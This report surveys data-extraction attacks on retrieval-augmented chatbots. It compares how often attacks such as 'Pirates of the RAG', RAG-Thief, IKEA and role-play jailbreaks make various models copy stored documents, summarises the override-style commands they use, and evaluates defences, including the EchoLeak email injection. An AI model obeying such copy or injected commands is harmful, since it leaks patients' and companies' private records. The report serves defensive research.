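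The fifth attack is "Pirates of the RAG", the topic-based attack by Di Maio and colleagues. It gives each topic from the stolen documents a score, which falls when queries about that topic return duplicates, and it stops when every score has reached zero. For each query, a small language model writes an anchor text about three topics, usually ones with high scores. The attack can run on a home computer and took 11 to 15 seconds to write a query. In 300 rounds, it copied 20% of the Wikipedia chatbot's database and 27% of the biomedical one's. When it ran until it stopped, it copied 79% and 89%, but this took 9,805 and 8,155 rounds.

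RAG-Thief, by Jiang and colleagues, starts from a stolen passage and has a language model guess what comes before and after it. The guesses become the next anchor texts, because they are likely to resemble neighbouring passages in the database. (CopyBreak, in the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues, comes from the same paper.) Because of all this guessing, RAG-Thief generated 40 to 50 times as much text as "Pirates of the RAG" in attacks on Qwen3-8B. It extracted slightly more of the financial texts and less of everything else.

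### Two factors and their product

Zhang and colleagues count a query as triggering a leak if the reply reproduces more than half of at least one fetched document. They measure this with the recall version of ROUGE-L, which divides the length of the longest shared series of words by the length of the document. The score therefore doesn't drop when a reply copies several documents or adds a long answer.

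With *N* queries and *k* documents per query, the three measures are the trigger rate *T*, the variety *V* and the cumulative leakage *C*:

$$T=\frac{\text{queries that trigger a leak}}{N}\qquad V=\frac{\text{different documents fetched}}{N\times k}\qquad C=\frac{\text{different documents leaked}}{N\times k}$$

Variety is the same quantity as the fetching score in the 2026 benchmark. The finding is that

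$$C\approx T\times V$$

For "Pirates of the RAG" on the Enron emails, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are near opposite extremes. With GPT-5.1, 99.0% of queries triggered a leak and 85.7% of the slots held different emails. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.85, and the observed leakage was 0.83. With DeepSeek-V3, the search did nearly as well, with different emails in 75.4% of the slots, but only 12.0% of queries triggered a leak. The product is 0.09, and the observed leakage was 0.07.

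| Model | Trigger rate | Variety | Product | Observed leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.0% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| o4-mini | 88.4% | 84.9% | 75.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5% | 88.8% | 77.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.5% | 81.2% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

The product works well when a model copies either everything it received or nothing. If half of the queries get complete copies and the other half get refusals, about half of the fetched documents leak. The models often behaved this way. Raising the threshold for a leak from 30% of a document to 90% only lowered o4-mini's leakage in the same attack on the scientific texts from 52.1% to 52.0%.

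The product can be too low if queries fetch the same document repeatedly, because a document that one query fails to extract may leak through another. If *m* queries fetch a document and each triggers a leak with probability *T*, the chance that it leaks at least once is

$$1-(1-T)^m$$

With *T* = 0.4, this is 40% for one attempt but 64% for two. In the random-web-text attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, the product was 15.0% on the scientific texts, while the observed leakage was 18.8%.

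Partial copying has the opposite effect. When IKEA attacked DeepSeek-V3 on the financial texts, 71.8% of queries triggered a leak and the variety was 61.1%. The product of these is 44%, but only 22.9% leaked. Many replies must have reproduced just one or two documents out of five, which is enough to count as a trigger.

### What changes with the model and what changes with the database

In the table above, the trigger rate ranges from 12% to 100% and the variety only from 75% to 89%. Changing the model therefore mostly affects whether the documents come out. A different database mostly changes which documents the queries fetch. For "Pirates of the RAG" on Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the trigger rate was at least 98.5% on all four databases, but the variety was 50.5% on the medical texts, 52.9% on the scientific ones, 65.4% on the financial ones and 88.4% on Enron.

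The separation isn't complete. DeepSeek-V3 leaked in response to 12% to 17% of the same attack's queries on three databases, but to 90% on the financial texts. Qwen3-235B's trigger rate also rose on those texts, from between 42% and 59% to 97%. Something about the content evidently affects how often some models leak, as it did in the 2026 benchmark.

Chance also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues repeated "Pirates of the RAG" on the medical texts with Qwen2.5-14B at five temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Leakage ranged from 39% to 57% with no steady trend. The trigger rate stayed above 91%, so most of the variation came from the search. This attack chooses its next topics from the replies, so a small change in one reply can lead it to different topics. A ten-point gap between two results may therefore be due to chance.

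### A share of the slots, not of the database

The leakage figures in LeakDojo are shares of the retrieval slots. When Gemini 3 Flash leaked 88.3% on Enron, the attacker obtained about 883 emails, or 0.15% of the database. Leakage on the medical texts was only 50.1%, but those documents, about 501 in all, made up nearly 14% of the medical database.

Cohen and colleagues instead divided by the number of stored documents. Their 80.6% was 806 of 1,000 documents, obtained with 16,000 slots, so as a share of the slots it is only

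$$\frac{806}{16{,}000}\approx 5.0\%$$

Even a perfect attack could not have exceeded 1,000/16,000, or 6.25%. Comparing 80.6% directly with LeakDojo's 88.3% would make two very different outcomes look similar.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues ran "Pirates of the RAG" for up to 6,000 queries, apparently on the medical texts. It covered 30% of the database after 500 queries, 47% after 1,000 and 84% after 6,000. By then the system had filled 30,000 slots, and the share that brought in a new document had fallen from about 44% after 500 queries to 10%. The last thousand queries added 1.5% of the database, or about 55 documents.

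### Which command works on which model

The trigger rates also help show how much a jailbreak contributes. The table lists them for the Enron emails, with a short description of each attack's command.

| What the command asks for | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To repeat the context (random web text) | 88.5% | 84.5% | 31.7% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
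| To copy the text before the question (Harvard-led team) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 49.5% |
| To return all documents, in a role-play (Cohen and colleagues) | 83.0% | 93.0% | 88.5% | 83.5% | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| To repeat everything before answering (RAG-Thief) | 61.0% | 4.0% | 46.7% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| To answer briefly, then copy the context ("Pirates of the RAG") | 100% | 99.0% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 58.5% | 12.0% |
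| To ignore earlier questions and return stored text (IKEA) | 48.0% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 27.5% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

The role-play was the most dependable command, and the only one that worked on more than half of the queries with every model. But for each model, at least one plain request did as well or better, so an attacker who could try several commands would not have needed the role-play. It would have been a good choice for an attacker who could try only one command and did not know which model the system used.

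If a query brought back no documents, the original version of "Pirates of the RAG" repeated it with another command from a list of four. LeakDojo gave each attack a single fixed command, so DeepSeek-V3 might have leaked more than the 6.8% measured if it had faced the original attack.

These figures reflect both the command and the anchor text, since each attack fetched different emails. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues paired every attack's command with every attack's anchor texts, using Qwen3-8B and the scientific texts. The table gives each command's trigger rate averaged over the six sets of anchors, then its leakage with the anchors from "Pirates of the RAG".

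| Source of the command | Average trigger rate | Leakage with the same anchors |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 99.8% | 63.2% |
| Role-play | 99.3% | 62.0% |
| Harvard-led team | 96.2% | 61.7% |
| "Pirates of the RAG" | 90.9% | 56.3% |
| Random web text | 60.1% | 33.2% |
| IKEA | 40.7% | 29.8% |

This is the like-for-like comparison missing from Cohen and colleagues' original experiment, although it covers only one model. With identical methods for choosing documents, the role-play extracted 62.0% and a plain request to copy the preceding text extracted 61.7%. The vaguer request to repeat the context extracted much less. Ordering the model to ignore what came before was the least effective, as in the 2026 benchmark.

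The anchor text affected leakage far more than the choice among good commands. With the same role-play command, leakage was 6.5% using the anchors from Cohen and colleagues and 62.0% using those from "Pirates of the RAG".

### Do models that follow instructions better leak more?

Zhang and colleagues compared each model's trigger rate with its score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The correlation was *r* = 0.578 (*p* = 0.039), meaning that if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The positive correlation fits the Harvard-led team's finding that instruction tuning greatly increased copying.

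The evidence is weaker than it looks from the correlation of 0.578, which accounts for about a third of the variation between models (0.578² ≈ 0.33). The *p*-value corresponds to 13 models, although the paper describes 14 and lists scores for 15. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The models also differ in safety training, age and developer, any of which could affect leakage.

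The choice of command can reverse which model leaks more often. GPT-5.1 scored 86 on IFEval and DeepSeek-V3 scored 76. On Enron, "Pirates of the RAG" triggered a leak on 99% of queries with GPT-5.1 and 12% with DeepSeek-V3, but RAG-Thief did so on 4% with GPT-5.1 and 97% with DeepSeek-V3. Testing only RAG-Thief would have made GPT-5.1 look well protected.

The largest model in a family was not always the easiest to attack. Qwen3-235B has almost thirty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and a similar IFEval score. On Enron, it leaked less than Qwen3-8B under "Pirates of the RAG" and about as much under RAG-Thief. Among the older models the Harvard-led team tested, larger ones tended to copy more.

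The selection includes no model from Anthropic, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from late 2025, so the results don't directly show how well models released during 2026 resist these attacks. But they give a reason not to assume that newer models are safer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest IFEval score in the study, and "Pirates of the RAG" made it leak on at least 98.5% of queries on every database.

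### Rerankers, rewriters and summarisers

Zhang and colleagues also measured how rerankers, rewriters and summarisers change leakage and faithfulness, which is the share of an answer's statements that the fetched documents support. A language model judged faithfulness. For this test they used six models and questions from a public benchmark, apparently instead of the attacks' own queries.

The table gives averages over the six models. Each row adds one component to the system in the row above, and each cell lists variety, leakage and faithfulness in that order.

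| System | Scientific texts | Medical texts | Financial texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83% / 5.7% / 81% | 52% / 11.5% / 72% | 87% / 24.7% / 75% |
| With a reranker | 83% / 6.2% / 75% | 52% / 10.6% / 65% | 84% / 20.1% / 73% |
| With a rewriter as well | 79% / 6.4% / 64% | 69% / 11.4% / 56% | 89% / 17.6% / 71% |
| With a summariser as well | 79% / 0.6% / 35% | 69% / 7.7% / 52% | 89% / 6.8% / 61% |

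The reranker had little effect on which documents the system fetched, and the researchers found no significant correlation between its use and any of their leakage measures. This makes sense because a reranker mostly reorders documents the search has already found.

The rewriter turns each query into several variants before the search. The researchers conclude that it helps attackers, since it made poor queries fetch a wider range of documents. Variety rose from 52% to 69% on the medical texts but fell slightly on the scientific texts, and the results with real attacks count against this conclusion. On the medical texts, averaged over eight further models, the rewriter lowered variety from 46% to 30% for RAG-Thief, from 38% to 30% for random web text, and by three points for "Pirates of the RAG". It raised variety by one point for the attack of Cohen and colleagues. The rewriter's instructions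 described the database's subject, so it may have turned unrelated scraps of web text into similar medical questions.

The summariser reduced leakage most. On the scientific texts, it removed about nine-tenths of the leakage but also cut faithfulness from 64% to 35%. The trade-off was much better on the financial texts, where leakage fell by three-fifths and faithfulness by ten percentage points. On the medical texts, leakage fell on average but rose for two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

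### Faithful answers and copied documents

Across models and set-ups, more faithful systems leaked more. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off. Staying close to the sources makes an answer more accurate but also reveals more of them.

Part of the link may arise because the test can count a well-sourced answer to a legitimate question as a leak. With the basic system, 31 of the 200 questions about the scientific texts triggered a leak from Qwen2.5-14B, and the replies revealed 31 documents. The product rule would have predicted 128. Replies that each reproduce a single document look more like ordinary answers that quote their best source than like responses to a command to copy everything.

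The link between leakage and faithfulness also depends heavily on one model, Gemma 3 27B, which leaked the most in nearly every set-up and was usually the most faithful too. Calculated from the published figures for the 24 combinations of model and set-up, the correlation falls without Gemma from 0.57 to 0.48 on the scientific texts, from 0.51 to 0.07 on the medical ones and from 0.83 to 0.67 on the financial ones.

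Kimi K2 shows that a model can stay faithful to its sources without copying long passages from them. With the basic system on the medical texts, its faithfulness was 79% and its leakage 5%, compared with 88% and 22% for Gemma. Leakage also tended to be higher when answers were less relevant to the question, with correlations of −0.65 on the financial texts and −0.80 on the medical ones. The researchers call this relationship marginal, but it is stronger than that on these two databases.

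### The same attack at the top and at the bottom

The attack by Cohen and colleagues fetched the least varied documents of the six attacks on every database in LeakDojo, but the most varied on average in the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues. Both teams used Enron emails and 200 queries, but the attack filled only 14% to 17% of the retrieval slots with distinct emails in LeakDojo, compared with 90.5% in the benchmark.

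The most likely cause is the embedding model, since the attack loses much of its variety when the attacker and target use different ones. Neither paper's appendix names the attacker's model in the main comparison, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the system is configured, which suggests a mismatch. In the benchmark's separate test on Enron, variety never exceeded 43.5% with mismatched models, so the 90.5% in its main results almost certainly came from an attacker using the same model as the target.

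A mismatch may not be the whole explanation, because the lowest mismatched result in the benchmark was 25.5%, well above LeakDojo's 14% to 17%. LeakDojo also required documents to reach a minimum similarity to the query, which would penalise suffixes that are far from any real text. This requirement cannot have blocked most searches, since the role-play triggered leaks on 55% to 98% of the Enron queries.

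Another possible cause is that LeakDojo may have searched with the anchor text alone, so that the command could not affect retrieval. In the experiment that combined every command with every set of anchors, the variety for random web text stayed between 37.6% and 37.9% whether the command was a few words or a whole role-play. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a longer command reduced the number of different documents fetched by up to 40%. Searching with the anchor text alone would have put the attack of Cohen and colleagues at a particular disadvantage, because it tunes each suffix so that the command and suffix together land on the target. It would also mean that the independence of command and anchors was partly built into the experiment.

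Rerunning the attack in LeakDojo with the correct embedding model, and with the whole query embedded, would show how much each cause contributes. Until then, the benchmark's figure is the better estimate of what an attacker who knows the embedding model could achieve, and LeakDojo's is probably closer for an outsider with only a chat window.

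## Which defences reduce what is recovered

A stored document leaks only if the system fetches it and the model then reveals it. An operator can make either step less likely, or change what the database holds so that a leak does less harm. The evidence on these options is thin. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Few papers tested attackers who adapt to the defence. *SoK*, a review by Bodea and colleagues of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, also found a gap between proposed defences and mature ones.

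### Refusing to fetch weak matches

A basic system fetches the *k* nearest documents, however far away they are. A similarity threshold restricts it to documents whose similarity to the query exceeds a set value. This makes the adaptive attack of Cohen and colleagues much less effective. In the clinic example, the attack's target had a negative similarity to all three records, so the system would have fetched nothing with any threshold above zero.

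In Qi and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, a similarity threshold of 0 made no difference to any attack. At 0.3, attacks with random or specially constructed anchors fetched far fewer different documents, while CopyBreak and IKEA lost little. On the medical dialogues, CopyBreak and IKEA queries typically had a similarity of about 0.4 to the documents they fetched, compared with about 0.2 for the adaptive attack. At 0.5 and above, nearly every attack fetched almost nothing, but the system also missed many documents that ordinary questions needed.

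The fetching score is the number of different documents fetched divided by the total number fetched, and a threshold lowers both. With a threshold in place, the adaptive attack's average score fell from 60.9% to 24.0%, a drop from about 365 different documents to at most 144. IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, which could still mean that it recovered fewer different documents. For example, if the threshold cut the total fetched from 600 to 400 and the different documents from 147 to 125, the score would rise to 31%.

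In 2024, the researchers who introduced two-part attack queries tested a threshold on the distance between the query and document embeddings, using Llama-2-7B and the medical dialogues. The threshold is a maximum, so lower values are stricter. The last column shows how much the system's answers to ordinary questions overlap with the doctors' real replies.

| Maximum distance | Near-copies, untargeted attack | Medical records, targeted attack | Answer quality (ROUGE-L) |
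|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129 | 122 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 123 | 118 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 127 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 112 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 73 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A similarity threshold of 0.6 almost completely stopped the attack that used random web text and reduced answer quality only slightly. It barely affected the attacker who asked about named diseases, because those queries resemble patients' questions. A threshold only filters out queries that are not close to the stored texts, and an attacker who knows the subject of the database can write queries that are close enough to pass.

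For embeddings of length 1, distance and cosine similarity are two forms of the same measure:

$$\cos(q,d)=1-\frac{\lVert q-d\rVert^2}{2}$$

A distance of 0.6 then corresponds to a similarity of 0.82. In the benchmark, a threshold of 0.7 was already too strict for ordinary use, but 0.82 did little harm here. The two tests used different questions and measures of usefulness, and embedding models also differ in how similar they make unrelated texts. Operators therefore can't copy a threshold from another system and have to test their own on real questions.

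### Fewer documents and fewer questions

A smaller *k* and a limit on queries both lower the ceiling on what the model can receive. If a user may send 50 queries and the system fetches three documents for each, then

$$\text{documents exposed}\le N\times k=50\times 3=150$$

This is 15% of a database of 1,000 documents and 0.15% of one with 100,000. No wording of the command can raise it.

The ceiling applies per account and per period. If the limit resets every day, one account could receive up to 54,750 documents in a year, and ten accounts could receive ten times as many. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect attackers to spread their queries over several accounts. A limit also does little to protect a particular patient, since an attacker who already knows Anna Berg's name may need only one query.

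Both measures also affect legitimate users. A doctor with 60 questions in a day would exceed the limit of 50, and a question that draws on five records gets a poorer answer if the system fetches only three. Lowering *k* gives less protection if the model would copy only part of a long prompt anyway.

### Telling the model not to copy

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt. When the Harvard-led team told Llama-3-8B not to repeat anything from the context, the share of the original text the team could reconstruct fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%. In the 2026 benchmark, an instruction to withhold raw and private information reduced copying in most attacks but had little effect on the IKEA attack, which does not rely on requests for copies. He et al. found that such an instruction stopped plain requests on three of four models but hardly affected their tuned jailbreak.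 Rules against membership questions had similarly mixed results.

The Harvard-led team also changed how the model processes its prompt. Language models give different weight to text depending on its position, and the team suspected that this made an attacker's request at the end of the prompt too influential. A technique called position-insensitive encoding puts the user's query and the fetched documents in one group, whose members the model treats equally, and keeps the system prompt outside it. This lowered the reconstructed share to 58.0%, and to 52.3% when combined with the instruction. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a commercial model does not have.

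### Summarising before answering

Summarising the retrieved documents limits how much of their wording can reach the attacker. In tests with the two-part query, a second model picked out the parts of each document relevant to the query, and the answering model received only those parts. In the untargeted attack on the medical dialogues, near-copies fell from 113 to 52 when the second model was told not to reword the text, and to 44 when it was not told this. On Enron, they fell from 182 to 127 and 98 respectively.

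Summaries made little difference to the targeted attack on Enron, which obtained 12 personal items without them and 11 and 12 in the two tests with them. A good summary keeps whatever answers the question, and here the question was about contact details.

Summarising cut the answers' overlap with the doctors' real replies from 0.39 to 0.13, while the model without retrieval scored 0.10. By this measure, summarising removed about nine-tenths of the benefit of retrieval. The measure gives low scores to short or reworded answers, so the true loss may be smaller. (The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes this drop to the similarity threshold, but the original tables show it for summarising.) LeakDojo's summariser also reduced both leakage and faithfulness, by amounts that varied greatly between databases.

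In the 2026 benchmark, the operator instructed the answering model itself to summarise and to include no more than the query required. On Vietnamese medical texts, this reduced the wording similarity between replies and fetched documents from 99% to 13% for the adaptive attack, and from 100% to 4% for random tokens. An unrelated anchor helps the defender here because the model finds nothing relevant to summarise and may return an empty answer. On Chinese medical texts, the similarity for the adaptive attack was still 21%, down from 53%.

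### Screening questions

An operator can have a language model read each query and reject those that look like attempts to steal data. Zhang and colleagues tested this defence in LeakDojo, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge the queries and DeepSeek-V3 to answer them from the database of financial texts. The table gives leakage as a share of the 1,000 retrieval slots.

| Attack | Without the screen | With the screen |
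|---|---|---|
| Copying request (Harvard-led team) | 57.5% | 0.2% |
| "Pirates of the RAG" | 48.7% | 0.2% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% |
| IKEA, with an added command | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| Role-play (Cohen and colleagues) | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Random web text | 7.3% | 0.6% |

The screen cut leakage to below 1% for five of the six attacks. The copying request, for example, extracted two documents instead of 575. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the commands' open demands for repetition, which are easy to recognise. When they reworded the attacks, most regained much of the lost leakage or exceeded the original level.

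IKEA's result depends on the command that LeakDojo added to it. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, where IKEA sent only ordinary questions, a similar screen stopped most attacks but not IKEA. The screen judges the text of a single query, so it can't distinguish a thief asking about hay fever tablets from a patient asking the same question.

Screens also wrongly flag questions from honest users. In the test of membership attacks described earlier, a small detector flagged 15% of ordinary questions, which would be a serious nuisance in a busy clinic. A screen's effectiveness can also depend on the language of the prompt. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a screen that stopped extraction prompts in English but left 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

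### Checking answers for overlap

The system can also compare each answer with the fetched documents before sending it. Zhang and colleagues added a check that blocked any answer whose ROUGE-L overlap with the fetched text was above 0.5. This reduced what the reworded attacks obtained by 42% to 72%, depending on the attack. Such a check may also block good answers, since a patient who asks for the exact wording of an instruction should get a close copy.

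Stricter checks can eliminate long copied passages and still fail to protect the facts. Liu and colleagues built a test system that blocked such passages by looking for shared runs of eight words. Copying of 20 tokens or more fell to 0.0%. With Qwen3-8B as the model, an attacker who could adapt over three queries still recovered 48.3% of the private facts the researchers had hidden in the documents. At the clinic, an answer that gave the attacker Anna Berg's number in a newly worded sentence would pass the check.

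Operators can search answers for names and numbers as well as for copied passages, but these filters also let some through. One method in the survey replaces personal details in the text with substitutes, but still had leakage rates of 0.17 on medical dialogues and 0.33 on questions about Enron emails. Replacing every named person, place and organisation can lower the share of relevant documents the search finds by up to 35%.

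### Six guardrails, judged by argument

Cohen and colleagues compared six defences against five kinds of attack. Three are the ones this report covers. The other two are poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful documents in the database, and the researchers' own self-copying email, which they call a worm.

| Guardrail | Membership inference | Entity extraction | Document extraction | Poisoning | Worm |
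|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over who may add documents | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents | Prevents |
| Limit on queries | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Similarity threshold | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| Human review of inputs and answers | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Limit on the length of inputs | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
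| Automatic screening of inputs and answers | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |

The ratings are based on reasoning, not tests. Cohen and colleagues did not run their attack against any of the six guardrails, so one rated "reduces" could stop a tenth of the leakage or nearly all of it. No guardrail is rated "prevents" against membership inference or extraction. The researchers explain that these attacks need only repeated questions, which a question-and-answer chatbot is designed to accept.

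Cohen and colleagues expect a length limit to keep out long jailbreaks, but in another experiment a five-word request was enough to copy hundreds of emails. They also expect query limits, thresholds, length limits and screening together to have a negligible effect on usability if the operator configures them well. In the benchmark, however, strict thresholds excluded useful documents, which shows that the range of good settings can be narrow. Human review would catch an obvious copy of a patient's record, but reviewers tire, and a chatbot that waits for a person to approve every answer loses much of its purpose.

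### Storing something less sensitive

An operator can change the text the model receives without changing the search or the model. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each record with a synthetic one that keeps its useful content. A language model lists the important attributes of the collection, such as symptoms and advice, extracts them from each record and writes a new record from them. A second model compares the new record with the original and points out anything private, and a third rewrites the record until the second finds no more problems. The operator does this once, in advance. The system still searches the originals but passes the synthetic versions to the answering model.

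The researchers attacked GPT-3.5 with 250 queries, retrieving one document per query (*k* = 1). The defence reduced near-copies of medical dialogues from 67 to 0, and the medical records obtained by the targeted attack from 75 to 0. When the collection was encyclopedia text mixed with Enron contact details, the personal items obtained by the targeted attack fell from 167 to 0. Simple paraphrasing was much less effective, leaving 50 near-copies and 28 personal items.

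Replacing the original texts with synthetic ones largely preserved answer quality in the tests, though the medical test is weak evidence of this. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.077 without retrieval, 0.079 with the original records and 0.094 with the synthetic ones. Because the originals barely improved the answers, the test cannot show that the replacements preserved their value. The general-knowledge questions are better evidence. On four sets of questions, the synthetic texts kept between about two-thirds and all of the gain from the original texts, and on two sets they slightly exceeded it.

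The leak counts cover copied passages, close overlap in wording and exact personal details. A synthetic record could score zero and still include a rare illness, an age and a town that together let a neighbour identify the patient. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no strict privacy guarantee. It also gives little protection to an operator who fears that a rival service will steal its database, because the synthetic version can be stolen too and is useful for the same reasons as the original.

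### A guarantee for each document

Differential privacy does provide a strict guarantee. It limits how much any one document can affect the system's answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the standard definition. A randomised system *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one document and any set *E* of possible answers,

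$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Let *E* be all answers that contain Anna Berg's seven-digit phone number, and let *D′* be the clinic's database with her record replaced by another. If the number appears nowhere else, the system might produce it by luck once in ten million answers. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the real database can raise this probability to at most

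$$2.72\times 10^{-7}+10^{-6}\approx 1.3\times 10^{-6}$$

or about 1.3 in a million. The bound holds for every possible query, so a jailbreak cannot raise it. It also covers membership inference. For a single answer with ε = 1, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most about 2.7% of stored documents.

Producing good answers under this restriction is difficult. The usual method is to add random noise. A model choosing among 50,000 tokens at each step has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token replies, and adding enough noise at every step to hide one document's influence can ruin the text. In one method covered by Liu and colleagues' survey, the model's predictions broke down under very strict settings (ε between 0.01 and 0.05).

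Tang and colleagues' system fetches a set of documents and has the model answer the question separately from each one. It counts how many of the answers contain each word and releases the few most frequent words as keywords. The model then writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without the documents. For example, if 20 of 30 answers mention antihistamines, the system releases that word but not a phone number that appears in only one answer.

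The system releases the top words only if the count of the last word on the list is clearly higher than that of the next word. Changing one document changes one answer, which can move each count by at most 1 and the gap between them by at most 2. If the gap is larger than 2, removing any one document would leave the list unchanged. Because the gap depends on private data, the system adds noise to it before testing it. If the test fails, the model answers without keywords.

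This suits questions that many documents answer in the same few words. In Tang and colleagues' two question sets, most correct answers are only one to four tokens long. It would be of little use to a doctor who needs the details of one unusual case, because the guarantee is meant to hide what only one document contains.

Privacy losses also accumulate across questions. In the simplest accounting, 30 questions with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 30, and e<sup>30</sup> is about ten trillion, too large to be a meaningful limit. *Private-RAG* (2025) therefore sets a total privacy budget for all queries and stops before the total exceeds it. With a budget of 10 and an ε of 0.1 per question, the system could answer 100 questions. More refined accounting allows more, but a public chatbot with a fixed budget would eventually have to stop using its documents.

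### Fetching only what the user may read

The remaining defence is to check the user's permissions before handing over a document, as an ordinary records system does. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes the common ways to do this. The operator can label each document with the people or roles allowed to read it and search only the documents open to the user, or keep a separate index for each group. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) places a gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate applies a policy written by an accountable person and never reads the text of the request.

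If user *u* has no permission to read document *d*, the first factor in the probability of a leak becomes zero:

$$P(\text{leak of } d\text{ to }u)=0\times P(\text{model reveals } d\mid d\text{ fetched})=0$$

A jailbreak can raise only the second factor. Suppose the clinic lets each patient's account search only that patient's record. Even if Tom Reyes jailbreaks the model completely, he can extract nothing beyond his own record, which he could already read. A tuned command or a planted backdoor is limited in the same way, since neither changes the list of permitted documents. The operator can treat everything in the prompt as already disclosed to the user and no longer has to predict which wordings will make the model reveal it.

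Conversations with several people need a stricter rule. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes checking every participant's permissions before any text reaches the model. If a doctor may read records A and B and a receptionist may read B and C, a chat between them should draw only on B. The answers will sometimes be less complete than those the doctor could get alone. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that access and privacy controls commonly make a system slower, less useful or less accurate in its searches. Permission checks also depend on correct labels. If someone marks a record as public by mistake, it is open to everyone.

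Permissions do not protect a public chatbot's proprietary database, because a thief who subscribes has the same permissions as any other customer. A company that sells legal or medical answers wants to use all of its documents to answer every customer's questions without letting any customer read them. But the system must retrieve a document to use it in an answer, and a jailbreak can then reveal it. The company has to rely on the partial defences or store only documents whose exposure it could tolerate.

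Permissions also do not stop an outsider who acts through a permitted user. In EchoLeak, Copilot fetched only documents the employee was allowed to read, but the attacker's email contained the instruction to send them out. Memory that an AI agent keeps separately for each user has a similar weakness. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this isolation stops other users from reading the memory, but private data can still leave through the outside tools the agent uses.
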